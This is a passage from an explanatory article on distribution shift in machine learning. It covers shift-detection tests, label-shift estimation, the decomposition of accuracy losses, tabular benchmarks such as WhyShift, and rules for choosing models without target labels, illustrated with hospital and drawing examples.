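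How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring a feature that might shift depends on how well the remaining features predict the label. Shape is right only 75% of the time, so ignoring colour loses a lot of accuracy. A clear photograph of a bird usually contains everything needed to identify the species, so a model that ignores the background may lose very little. The case for a worst-group objective is therefore strongest when the core features are sufficient, or when a failure in one group would be unacceptable however rare that group is. It is weakest when the developer has good reason to expect a particular target. For example, if a buyer has the same mix of patients as the source, the model that ignores the hospital would make more than three times as many errors as the one that uses it.

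## What can data from the deployment setting reveal?

A developer can use scans from a new hospital to check whether the inputs have changed, even before any doctor has diagnosed them. But the kind of shift depends on how the labels relate to the inputs, and she can't learn that from unlabelled scans unless she adds an assumption. However, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 commentary, notes that data from beyond the original test bed are often unavailable.

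### Detecting that something has changed

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number, such as the brightness of one pixel. For every possible value, it compares the share of each sample below that value, then takes the largest gap. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no shift, and the usual rule is to raise an alarm when it falls below 0.05. Testing many numbers at once makes false alarms more likely, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

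*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared ways of applying such tests to images, which have too many pixels for a simple comparison. The best approach overall was to run the images through a classifier trained on source data and apply the tests to its output probabilities.

An example shows why this can help. Suppose a classifier recognises ten equally common digits, and one digit disappears from the target. If the classifier is accurate, it gives that digit a probability near 1 for a tenth of the source images and almost none of the target images, so the gap is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 images in each sample and ten outputs to test, a gap of about 7.7 points triggers an alarm. Testing the 784 pixels of a small image instead raises the threshold to 10.2 points, because of the correction for the number of tests. No pixel's gap can exceed 10 points in this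 case, and most are much smaller.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of the study on the same two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They ran the KS test on single pixels and on 32 random combinations of pixels. They also ran maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all the pixels jointly by measuring how similar images are within and between the samples. They did not repeat the tests on classifier outputs. Their detection rates differed from those in the original study by 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

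The table gives the smallest tested number of target images at which the median p-value fell below 0.05. The fraction is the share of images altered, except in the third row, where it is the share of a class's images removed.

| Shift | KS on pixels, full shift | KS, half | KS, a tenth | MMD, full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Rotation, translation or zoom | 200 | 500 | Not by 10,000 | 200 |
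| Images of a class removed | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not by 10,000 | 500 |
| Adversarial changes | Not by 10,000 | Not by 10,000 | Not by 10,000 | No steady detection |

Noise changes many pixels, so the tests detected it easily. The missing class is a label shift. With 1,000 images, MMD detected it in 60% of trials on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS tests detected it in at most 27% and 13%. When Pullu and colleagues combined a missing class with altered images, all three tests detected the shift in every trial on MNIST and in about 60% on CIFAR-10.

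Adversarial changes are tiny alterations designed to make a classifier fail. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, the KS tests never detected these changes, and MMD detected them in only 7% of trials, even though they cause errors. The size of a detected shift is therefore not a reliable measure of harm. A harmless shift could also set off an alarm, for example if a new scanner brightened every image without affecting any diagnosis.

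Shifts in P(Y|X) can go undetected. Pullu and colleagues used 20 artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changes but the distribution of inputs does not. Most tests on single columns missed the change in four of the five families of streams, and in the fifth they detected an artifact of how the data were generated. MMD and other tests on several columns at once detected the change in all five families, but they had access to the true labels.

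Pullu and colleagues envisage using the model's own labels in deployment. These can't replace true labels for detecting whether the right diagnosis for a given scan has changed, because a fixed model gives the same output for the same scan either way.

Large datasets make both small shifts and irrelevant ones easier to find. Pullu and colleagues added artificial labels to 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and changed the labels' relation to the inputs partway through. When the change flipped between 5% and 10% of the labels, a fast version of MMD raised an alarm in 80% of the blocks of data with the change and 3% of those without. When the change flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels, neither of the two better tests worked reliably. KS tests on single columns raised an alarm everywhere, with or without the change, because columns resembling identification numbers differed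 between the samples.

### Estimating the new class frequencies

If the developer assumes a label shift, unlabelled data are enough to estimate how common each class has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's errors on the source for this. Suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and the classifier flags 90% of them and 20% of the healthy patients. Under a label shift, each class looks the same at the new hospital, so these two rates carry over. If a share π of the new patients has pneumonia, the classifier flags a share

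0.9π + 0.2(1 − π).

If it flags 34% of them, π is 20%. The developer can then correct the model's probabilities, as in logit adjustment, using the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one, which is 0.4 for pneumonia and 1.6 for health.

With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of equations,

Cw = μ,

where Cᵢⱼ is the share of source examples with prediction i and true class j, μᵢ is the share of target examples with prediction i, and wⱼ is the ratio of the new frequency of class j to the old one. The developer measures C on held-out source data and μ on the target, and solves for w. This requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that C is invertible, so that different class frequencies produce different predictions.

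A weak classifier barely satisfies the second condition. In the two-class case, the estimate of π divides any error in the flagged share by the difference between the two rates. With 1,000 target scans, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 2 points. If the classifier instead flagged 60% of pneumonia patients and 50% of healthy ones, the estimate's standard error would be about 16 points.

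The more serious risk is that the shift is not a label shift. Suppose the hospital receives fewer patients whose scans look like pneumonia, but the chance of pneumonia is still 82% among flagged patients and 11% among the others, as in the source. If the classifier flags 34% of the new patients, about 35% of all new patients have pneumonia. The table shows both explanations for 1,000 target scans.

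| | Label shift | Same chance of pneumonia given the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 340 | 340 |
| Pneumonia among flagged scans | 180 (53%) | 278 (82%) |
| Pneumonia among other scans | 20 (3%) | 73 (11%) |
| Pneumonia in total | 200 (20%) | 352 (35%) |
| Errors | 180 | 135 |

The unlabelled data are the same in both columns. More unlabelled scans would give the 34% more precisely without favouring either explanation.

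Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a label shift. If the classifier flagged only 15% of the new patients, the formula would give a pneumonia rate of −7%, which is impossible. Comparing the full distribution of inputs gives a stricter check, because under a label shift the target's input distribution must be a mixture of the source's distributions for pneumonia and healthy scans. Unlabelled data can never rule out a covariate shift, because any distribution of inputs is compatible with the old P(Y|X).

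Passing the first check is no guarantee either. In the earlier example with hospitals A and B, the model that relies on the hospital flags 12.5% of the source scans. When the mix of patients reverses, it flags 28.9%, although 10% of the patients have pneumonia in both cases. A test on the model's outputs would correctly detect a change, but the label-shift formula would give a pneumonia rate of 29%, almost three times the true value.

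A developer can use a few labels to choose between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well. If doctors examine 50 of the flagged patients in the table, they should find about 26 with pneumonia under the label shift and about 41 under the alternative. With a cut-off between the two numbers, the developer would pick the wrong explanation less than 3% of the time, if one of them is right.

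### What no algorithm can guarantee without target labels

Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this problem is not specific to one estimator. They consider an algorithm that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and three assumptions that might make it succeed: the inputs are distributed similarly in source and target, some candidate model has a low error on both, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions don't guarantee success.

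To see why the inputs must be similar, suppose all source patients are under 40 and all target patients are over 60. A cloudy patch might mean pneumonia at every age, or it might mean pneumonia in the young but an old scar in the elderly. In either case, a simple rule is right for all patients, and P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals because X includes age. But the labelled and unlabelled scans are also the same in both cases, so an algorithm has to treat the elderly patients' cloudy scans the same way in both, and any prediction it makes for one of those scans is wrong in one case.

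Even when source and target inputs look similar, a model trained on the source can fail on the target if no single model works well on both. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, the source contains only even ones, the target contains only odd ones, and each candidate model predicts one class above some threshold and the other below it. Every threshold divides the even and odd numbers in nearly the same proportions, so the two distributions look alike to these models. No input occurs in both distributions, so there is no shared input on which P(Y|X) could differ. The labels of the odd numbers could still be the reverse of those of the even numbers, in which case the best model for the source is the worst for the target.

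Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting does not remove these difficulties. Their theorems rule out a guarantee of success, but adaptation can still work in practice. In experiments by Mussard and colleagues, where the style of the images changed but the objects did not, adaptation with unlabelled target images worked consistently. The theorems imply that such results support using the method only on targets that differ from their sources in similar ways.

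### When label shift holds only roughly

Real shifts rarely match a definition exactly, so it matters how quickly the label-shift estimate gets worse as the shift departs from the definition. In the earlier example, 20% of the target patients have pneumonia. If the new hospital's scans make pneumonia slightly harder to see, and the classifier flags 80% of the patients who have it instead of 90%, the estimate drops to 17%. If instead the classifier flags 30% of the healthy patients rather than 20%, the estimate rises to 31%. Both flag rates change by 10 percentage points, but the second change causes four times as much error because there are four times as many healthy patients.

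*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods for adapting to unlabelled target data under such mixed shifts. It used more than 500 source-target pairs of image, text and tabular data, in which the class frequencies change and the inputs within each class may change too. Many of the methods failed when the class frequencies changed a lot, as would be expected of DANN and CORAL, which assume similar class frequencies in every domain.

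Garg and colleagues add two steps to the existing methods. During training, they balance the classes, using the model's predictions in place of the missing target labels. After training, they estimate the class frequencies in the target data and adjust the classifier to match. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the class frequencies had changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point when they hadn't.

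These results don't show that the correction is a good default, because the benchmark favours it. Garg and colleagues resampled the data to change the class frequencies, so there was a real label shift to correct. In the earlier example of a hospital that receives more patients with cloudy scans, there was no label shift, and the correction added errors.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into its causes

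With labelled target data, the developer can measure how much accuracy the model has lost and investigate why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* introduces DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which divides the drop in accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y|X). Changes in P(Y|X) can be measured only for inputs that occur in both the source and target data. If the source data includes no patients over 70, the developer can't tell how P(Y|X) has changed for them.

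DISDE therefore compares source and target on a shared distribution of inputs P₀, with density

p₀(x) ∝ pₛ(x)pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x)).

It is high only for inputs that are common in both. Let Rₛ(x) be the model's expected loss on input x when the label comes from the source, and Rₜ(x) the same for the target. The total increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

Eₜ[Rₜ] − Eₛ[Rₛ] = (E₀[Rₛ] − Eₛ[Rₛ]) + E₀[Rₜ − Rₛ] + (Eₜ[Rₜ] − E₀[Rₜ]).

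The first and third terms come from changes in the inputs, and the middle one from the change in P(Y|X). Estimating them takes four steps:

1. Pool the source and target inputs and train a second classifier to tell which of the two each input came from.
2. Weight the examples so that both samples resemble the shared distribution. If the samples are equally large, a source example's weight is the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and a target example's weight is the probability that it came from the source.
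3. Compute the model's average loss on each sample, with and without the weights.
4. Subtract these four averages from one another to get the three terms.

An input gets almost no weight if the second classifier confidently identifies the hospital it came from, because the other hospital has few similar patients.

Hypothetical error rates for three age groups illustrate the terms. The model is the same throughout, and age is the only input that matters in this example.

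| Age | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Error rate in source | Error rate in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 10% | 22.7% | 4% | 4% |
| 40 to 70 | 40% | 40% | 54.5% | 10% | 16% |
| Over 70 | 10% | 50% | 22.7% | 20% | 22% |

The error rate rises from 8.0% in the source to 17.8% in the target. Moving from the source's ages to the shared ages adds 2.9 percentage points. Replacing the source's labels with the target's at those ages adds 3.7 points, and moving from the shared ages to the target's ages adds the remaining 3.2. The Y|X shift therefore accounts for 38% of the increase.

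Each term suggests a different remedy, as Namkoong explains in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. If the first term is large, the source has too few of the difficult inputs that it shares with the target, so importance weighting may help. A large second term is a reason to record additional features or collect new data. If the third term is large, the target has difficult inputs that are rare or absent in the source, and the developer should label more of them.

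Case studies on census data tested whether DISDE finds causes that are already known. The task was to predict whether a person has a job. When the training data covered only people aged 25 or under and the target was the general population, DISDE attributed the loss mainly to the third term. When young people were merely overrepresented in training, the first term accounted for a substantial part of the loss. When a model was trained in West Virginia without information on education and used in Maryland, DISDE found a Y|X shift.

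Without target labels, the method can estimate only the first term, and estimating the middle term requires many labels. In the age example, 250 labelled target scans would leave the target's error rate on the shared distribution uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than any of the three terms. With 4,000 scans, the margin would be about 1.3 points.

The split also depends on the choice of shared distribution. If the comparison used the source's own ages, the Y|X term would be 2.6 points instead of 3.7. A label shift also contributes to the Y|X term, so a large one doesn't show that the simple correction for class frequencies would fail.

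### How common Y|X shifts are in tables

Most tests of algorithms use images and text, where the right label for a given input usually stays the same. For their WhyShift benchmark, Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to tables of census and traffic data to see which kind of shift causes performance to drop.

They first checked the standard benchmarks for tabular data, in which a model trained on one demographic group, such as white men, has to work on another, such as non-white women. They divided the model's error rate on the target group by the lowest error rate that a model trained for that group could achieve. For the usual datasets, this ratio was close to 1. The relation between inputs and label therefore largely carries over between groups, so these benchmarks give little evidence about shifts in that relation (Y|X shifts).

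WhyShift instead tests models trained in one place or year on data from another. It has five datasets and 22 settings, each with one source and up to 50 targets. Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods, including ERM with several kinds of model, distributionally robust optimisation, methods for balancing groups or classes, and methods that make predictions fairer. They tried 200 sets of hyperparameters for each method on each source-target pair, and trained more than 86,000 configurations in total.

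The table lists the seven shifts selected for closer study. The first six occurred naturally. The last is a covariate shift created by oversampling young Californians in the source and older ones in the target. The loss of accuracy and its division are for the best configuration of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy, across all methods and configurations, that a straight-line fit to source accuracy explains.

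| Prediction and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to Y\|X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
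| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

A model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy well under the two shifts that are mostly in the inputs, but much less well under the other five. This weakens the case for choosing among trained models by source accuracy. Liu and colleagues add that the relation becomes less consistent as Y|X shifts get stronger, but the five don't follow that pattern. Of the five, the accident data have the smallest Y|X share and by far the lowest R², while the taxi data have the largest share and the highest R².

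*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which collects 15 tasks from areas such as finance and healthcare, did find a linear trend between source and target accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because a trend across different tasks can arise when some tasks are easier than others on both source and target data. Such a trend is little help in predicting which of several models for one task will do best.

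Beyond the seven selected shifts, Liu and colleagues report that Y|X shifts explain most losses of more than 8 points. However, their figures are hard to reconcile. They say that the loss is "primarily" due to Y|X shifts in 80% of pairs, without defining "primarily", but also that the Y|X shift accounts for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%.

The number of pairs is also unclear. Liu and colleagues give 169 as both the number of pairs with large losses and the number of possible pairs in the selected settings. The second must be right, because the six natural settings have 50, 50, 50, 13, 3 and 3 targets, which add up to 169, and one of those pairs, the New York shift, has a loss of only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%. Both percentages would fit 47 pairs with large losses, with 41 above the first threshold and 33 above the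 second, or a multiple of those numbers. Y|X shifts predominate on any of these counts, but the evidence probably comes from fewer pairs than the text suggests.

It also comes from tables with few columns. The income data have nine features and the taxi data seven, so many relevant variables are missing, and a change in any of them appears as a Y|X shift. Liu and colleagues leave medical data for later work.

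The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift, and even between targets for the same source and task. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven settings. They lost as much accuracy as other methods from source to target, so their lead may come simply from fitting the source better. Methods for balancing or fairness did not clearly improve on the XGBoost models they were built on. Distributionally robust optimisation did well in three settings and badly in the rest, and its results depended heavily on hyperparameters.

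A 2024 revision of the paper, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts*, concludes more strongly that robust algorithms do no better than ordinary ones. It also finds that the model type and the way of choosing hyperparameters matter more than which set of targets the algorithm prepares for. The 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, extends the tests to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. It again finds that Y|X shifts are the most common kind and that robust methods have no advantage.

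Namkoong attributes the failure of distributionally robust optimisation to the worst-case distribution it optimised for, which did not resemble the real targets. When he and his colleagues trained tree ensembles on that distribution, accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved on the public health insurance task, but overall accuracy on the targets dropped a lot.

### Acting on the diagnosis

For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues extended DISDE to find the people for whom the relationship between income and the other data differed between the two places. They weighted both samples towards the shared distribution, trained an income model on each, and fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions. The branches with the largest differences contained college-educated people in fields such as management, business, law and education.

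Many of these jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the model lacked information about language. The underlying census survey included a question about how well people speak English, but the dataset left out the answers. When they added these as a feature, XGBoost's loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. All 22 methods improved in Puerto Rico.

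Adding the feature raised XGBoost's accuracy in California only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so a developer who tested it only on Californian data would have had no reason to keep it. The feature also didn't significantly improve accuracy in South Dakota, another state where the Californian models lost accuracy, so the benefit was specific to one target.

Liu and colleagues cautiously interpret the result as a sign that they found the missing variable, and that income depends on the recorded features in a similar way in both places once English is included. Part of the gain could have another explanation. In the dataset, 41% of people in California earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% in Puerto Rico. A feature that marks most Puerto Ricans as likely to earn less would therefore raise accuracy there even if language had little to do with their incomes. A rule that predicts a low income for everybody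 would be right 89% of the time in Puerto Rico, while the improved model was right about 79% of the time. That rule cannot identify any high earners, but it shows how much a change in class frequencies can affect accuracy. Correcting the original model for the new frequencies would be a natural comparison.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which target examples a developer labels. They added 250 records from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data, chosen either at random or from the group where the two income models' predictions differed. Choosing from that group was more effective for the five types of model they tried, though they call the result preliminary. Finding the group also required labelled data from Puerto Rico, so the comparison understates how much labelled data the targeted approach needs.

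Labelled target data also helped when used only to choose hyperparameters, without retraining. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Three used only Californian data and selected for average accuracy, equal accuracy across subgroups, or accuracy on the worst subgroup, with similar results. The fourth selected for accuracy on labelled data from Puerto Rico, which substantially improved both tree ensembles and distributionally robust optimisation but did little for the balancing methods.

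## Can one train several models and pick by validation?

A developer without target labels can still train several models and keep the one that is most accurate on held-out source examples. But this compares the models only on source accuracy, and they may rank differently on the target.

This can fail badly with the drawings from the earlier example, where shape is 75% reliable in both source and target but the reliability of colour falls from 90% to 10%. Suppose the developer has trained three models. The first predicts from colour, the second from shape, and the third, the mixed model, from colour on large drawings and shape on small ones. Half of the drawings are large, and size is unrelated to everything else.

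| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 10% |
| Mixed | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% |

Source validation ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. Training more candidates doesn't help, because she would still keep the one that uses colour best.

### Three selection rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm for domain generalization is incomplete without a method for choosing its hyperparameters, since that choice also depends on an assumption about the target. They compared three rules:

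- **Held-out source data.** Hold back a fifth of each source domain and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on the pooled examples. This assumes that source and target are similar.
- **A left-out source domain.** For each setting, train one model per source domain with that domain left out, and average the accuracies on the domains left out. Then retrain on all of them with the best setting. This assumes that the source and target domains are random draws from the same population of domains.
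- **Target data.** Choose the setting with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they allowed only one measurement per setting, at the end of training.

The 2021 version of their study extended the comparison to 14 algorithms and 58,000 networks. The table gives percentage accuracy on the hidden domains.

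| Dataset | Held-out source data | Left-out source domain | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average, ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| Average, CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |

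The dataset rows are for ERM. CORAL had the best average under all three rules, but it beat ERM by only 0.9 points with held-out source data. ERM scored 3.4 points lower with a left-out domain than with held-out source data, so the selection rule mattered more than the algorithm. CORAL's lead with a left-out domain was 1.8 points, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule.

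Most of these differences come from two datasets, Coloured MNIST and Terra Incognita. Together they account for about 90% of what ERM gained from target data, and Coloured MNIST alone accounts for over 60% of what it lost with a left-out domain.

Leaving out a domain probably loses here because Coloured MNIST has too few domains, even though the method seems closer to the real task. The colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Suppose the 90% domain is hidden. A network trained only on the 80% domain learns to follow colour and scores about 10% on the domain left out. A network trained only on the 10% domain learns the opposite rule and scores about 20%. Settings with which the network learns nothing score 50% both times, so validation picks them, and the network also scores 50% on the hidden domain. If the same happens when the 80%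 domain is hidden, and the network follows colour and scores 10% when the third domain is hidden, the average is 36.7%, which is exactly ERM's result.

Selection by source accuracy can also hide the differences between algorithms. Many of them add a penalty to the ordinary loss, and with a small enough penalty they behave like ERM. If the penalty discourages the network from using a feature that helps in the source, source validation favours settings where the penalty has little effect. This may be why IRM clearly beat ERM on Coloured MNIST only when target data were used for selection. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) similarly attributes the low scores of many methods in DomainBed to validation data that contain the same spurious correlation as the training data.

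Ye, Xie and colleagues use their theory to derive a different rule, which is to choose a model with high source accuracy whose features vary little between source domains. In their experiments, models chosen by this rule had higher target accuracy than models chosen by the rules they compared it with. Suppose the colour of the drawings matches the class in 95% of one source domain and 85% of another. Colour then has a variation of 0.1, and shape has a variation of zero. The colour model is 15 points more accurate on the source, so the developer would choose the shape model only if she deducted more than 15 points for a variation of 0.1. The right deduction depends on how much further the colour will change in the target. If colour is equally reliable in all the source domains, its variation is also zero, so no deduction for variation would lead her to choose the shape model.

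### Choosing by the worst class

A developer who cares about rare groups but has no attribute labels can select a model by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst. Yang and colleagues tested this rule and 13 others for deciding when to stop training. For each rule, they measured how much lower worst-group accuracy was than if training had stopped at the best point on the test set. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for the best rule and for overall accuracy.

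| Dataset | Loss with worst-class accuracy | Loss with overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| Merged X-rays from two hospitals | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| NICO++ (objects in six contexts) | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Living17 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.7 |
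| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of the 14 rules on ten datasets, counting one tie. Its advantage over overall accuracy was largest where one class is rare, as in CheXpert and MIMICNotes. On such data, a model can miss most of the rare class and still have high overall accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. Where the classes are about equally common, as in MetaShift and ImageNetBG, the two rules did almost equally well.

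The largest losses were on the merged X-rays, NICO++ and CelebA. The merged X-rays and CelebA have a spurious correlation, which can hide a failing group inside a class with high average accuracy. In the invented pneumonia data, the model that relies on the hospital correctly classifies 89.5% of pneumonia patients and 96.1% of healthy ones, while the model that ignores the hospital correctly classifies 85% of each. Worst-class accuracy therefore favours the model that relies on the hospital, although its worst-group accuracy is 40% and the other model's is 85%.

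Waterbirds also has a strong spurious correlation, and the loss there was only 0.8 points. But Sagawa and colleagues built its validation set with each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so the correlation is absent from the data used to pick the model. Yang and colleagues split the merged X-rays at random, which keeps the correlation in the validation set. The X-ray result is therefore a better guide for a developer who has only source data.

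Some of the measured loss is noise. The smallest group in the merged X-rays should have about 68 test scans, so its accuracy has a standard error of up to 6 points, and the stopping point that scores best on the test set does so partly by luck. The experiment also compared stopping points within training runs, which is easier than choosing between algorithms with different assumptions.

If the validation data had attribute labels, the developer could measure each model's worst-group accuracy directly and pick the best. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that researchers should treat this as oracle selection, at least for methods that supposedly need no group labels. A developer who has the labels can still use it. In the drawings, she would choose the shape model, provided she had thought to record colour.

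### Does higher source accuracy mean higher target accuracy?

Source validation would be good enough if better models on the source were also better on the target. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports this pattern for many models and several kinds of data. Accuracy drops on the target, but the models keep roughly the same order. The relation is close to a straight line after a transformation,

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b,

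where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A developer who knows a and b can predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. To rank models she needs only a positive a and little scatter around the line.

The pattern isn't universal. In the WhyShift tables, source accuracy explained as little as 4% of the variation in target accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), by Teney and colleagues, reports cases in which models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy, as in the three-model example. ID (in-distribution) and OOD (out-of-distribution) correspond to source and target.

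Teney and colleagues also argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. If all the candidates rely on the same features and differ only in how well they were trained, better training helps on both distributions, and their accuracies may form a rising line. A model that uses other features could still do much better on the target, and the line would not show this. A developer who trains ten versions of ERM and sees a straight line therefore learns little about how IRM or GroupDRO would perform.

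Another possibility is that the benchmarks contain the wrong shifts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on a spurious correlation. When these conditions hold, source and target accuracy should not be strongly and positively correlated. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show such a correlation, so they conclude that these benchmarks can't test whether removing spurious correlations helps.

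In the drawings, the shape model is right 75% of the time, so the test is useful only if colour matches the class in fewer than 75% of the target drawings. If colour matched in 80% of them, the colour model would still beat the shape model. The correlation would have weakened, but the benchmark would still give the higher score to the model that relies on it most. In the version of their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural events that break correlations, such as a pandemic. They also list the few existing datasets that pass their test.

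This criticism weakens DomainBed's result as evidence against invariance methods, but it does not show that they would perform better in practice. If source accuracy predicts accuracy at a real hospital used as a benchmark's target, then source validation works for that hospital. The developer still has to know whether source accuracy predicts accuracy on her own target.

Even when models with higher source accuracy also have higher accuracy on the target as a whole, they can do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for sets of target examples on which higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. Some of these sets contained more than half of the target data. Such a search will always find some examples that fit by chance, but chance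 is a less likely explanation here because the sets were large and their examples had something in common. The search requires target labels, so a developer without them can't use it to choose a model.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled target data

A developer with unlabelled target data can try to estimate each model's target accuracy and choose the model with the highest estimate. Researchers in domain adaptation call such a score a validator.

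Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates a model's target error from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model misclassifies 15% of the held-out source scans. The developer finds the confidence level that 15% of those scans fall below, say 0.7. If 28% of the target scans fall below 0.7, she estimates the target error at 28%. The method assumes that the share of low-confidence predictions keeps matching the share of errors. This might hold when the new scanner is blurry, but it may not when a correlation reverses, because a network that relies on the hospital's traces can be as confident as before and wrong.

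*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses several models at once. The agreement of two models is the share of examples for which they make the same prediction, so measuring it takes no labels. When the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the agreements of pairs of networks tend to lie on almost the same line. This gives a procedure with three steps:

1. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on source data and on unlabelled target data.
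2. Transform the agreements with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line to obtain a and b.
3. Apply that line to each model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

If the fit in the second step is poor, the accuracies may not lie on a line either. The method relies on a pattern observed among neural networks and is not guaranteed to work for other collections of models.

Another validator reuses importance weighting. It measures accuracy on held-out source examples but gives more weight to those that are common in the target. This weighting is correct under covariate shift.

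The table applies these scores to the three models, with colour equally reliable in every source domain. All figures are percentages.

| Score | Colour model | Mixed model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, overall or for the worst class | 90 | 82.5 | 75 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 90 | 82.5 | 75 |
| Importance-weighted source accuracy | 81 | 64 | 46 |
| Agreement on the line | 79 | 58 | 40 |
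| Worst-group source accuracy | 0 | 37.5 | 75 |
| True target accuracy | 10 | 42.5 | 75 |

Thresholded confidence estimates that each model's target accuracy equals its source accuracy, because each colour and each shape is as common in the target as in the source, so no model's confidence changes. The colour and shape models agree on 70% of source drawings but only 30% of target drawings, and the mixed model's agreement with either of them falls from 85% to 65%. These drops are evidence of a shift, and the agreement method lowers all three accuracy estimates, but it lowers the shape model's most. The quality of the linear fit can't expose the problem, because the three pairs of models give only two distinct points, which always lie on a line. Three invented models can't test whether the regularity holds among real networks, but they show what happens when it fails.

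No validator could reliably pick the best model in this example from the same data. Suppose the colour still matched the class in 90% of the target drawings, and the shape matched it in only 25%. Colour and shape would again point to the same class in 30% of the drawings, and the unlabelled drawings would be identical to those in the original target, with only the labels reversed. The colour model would then score 90%, the mixed model 57.5% and the shape model 25%. Any validator that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data must rank the models the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. To choose between the cases, the developer needs outside knowledge, for instance that shape defines the classes.

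### What each rule needs

| Rule | Data needed besides labelled source examples | Condition for choosing well |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out source accuracy | None | Models keep their order on the target |
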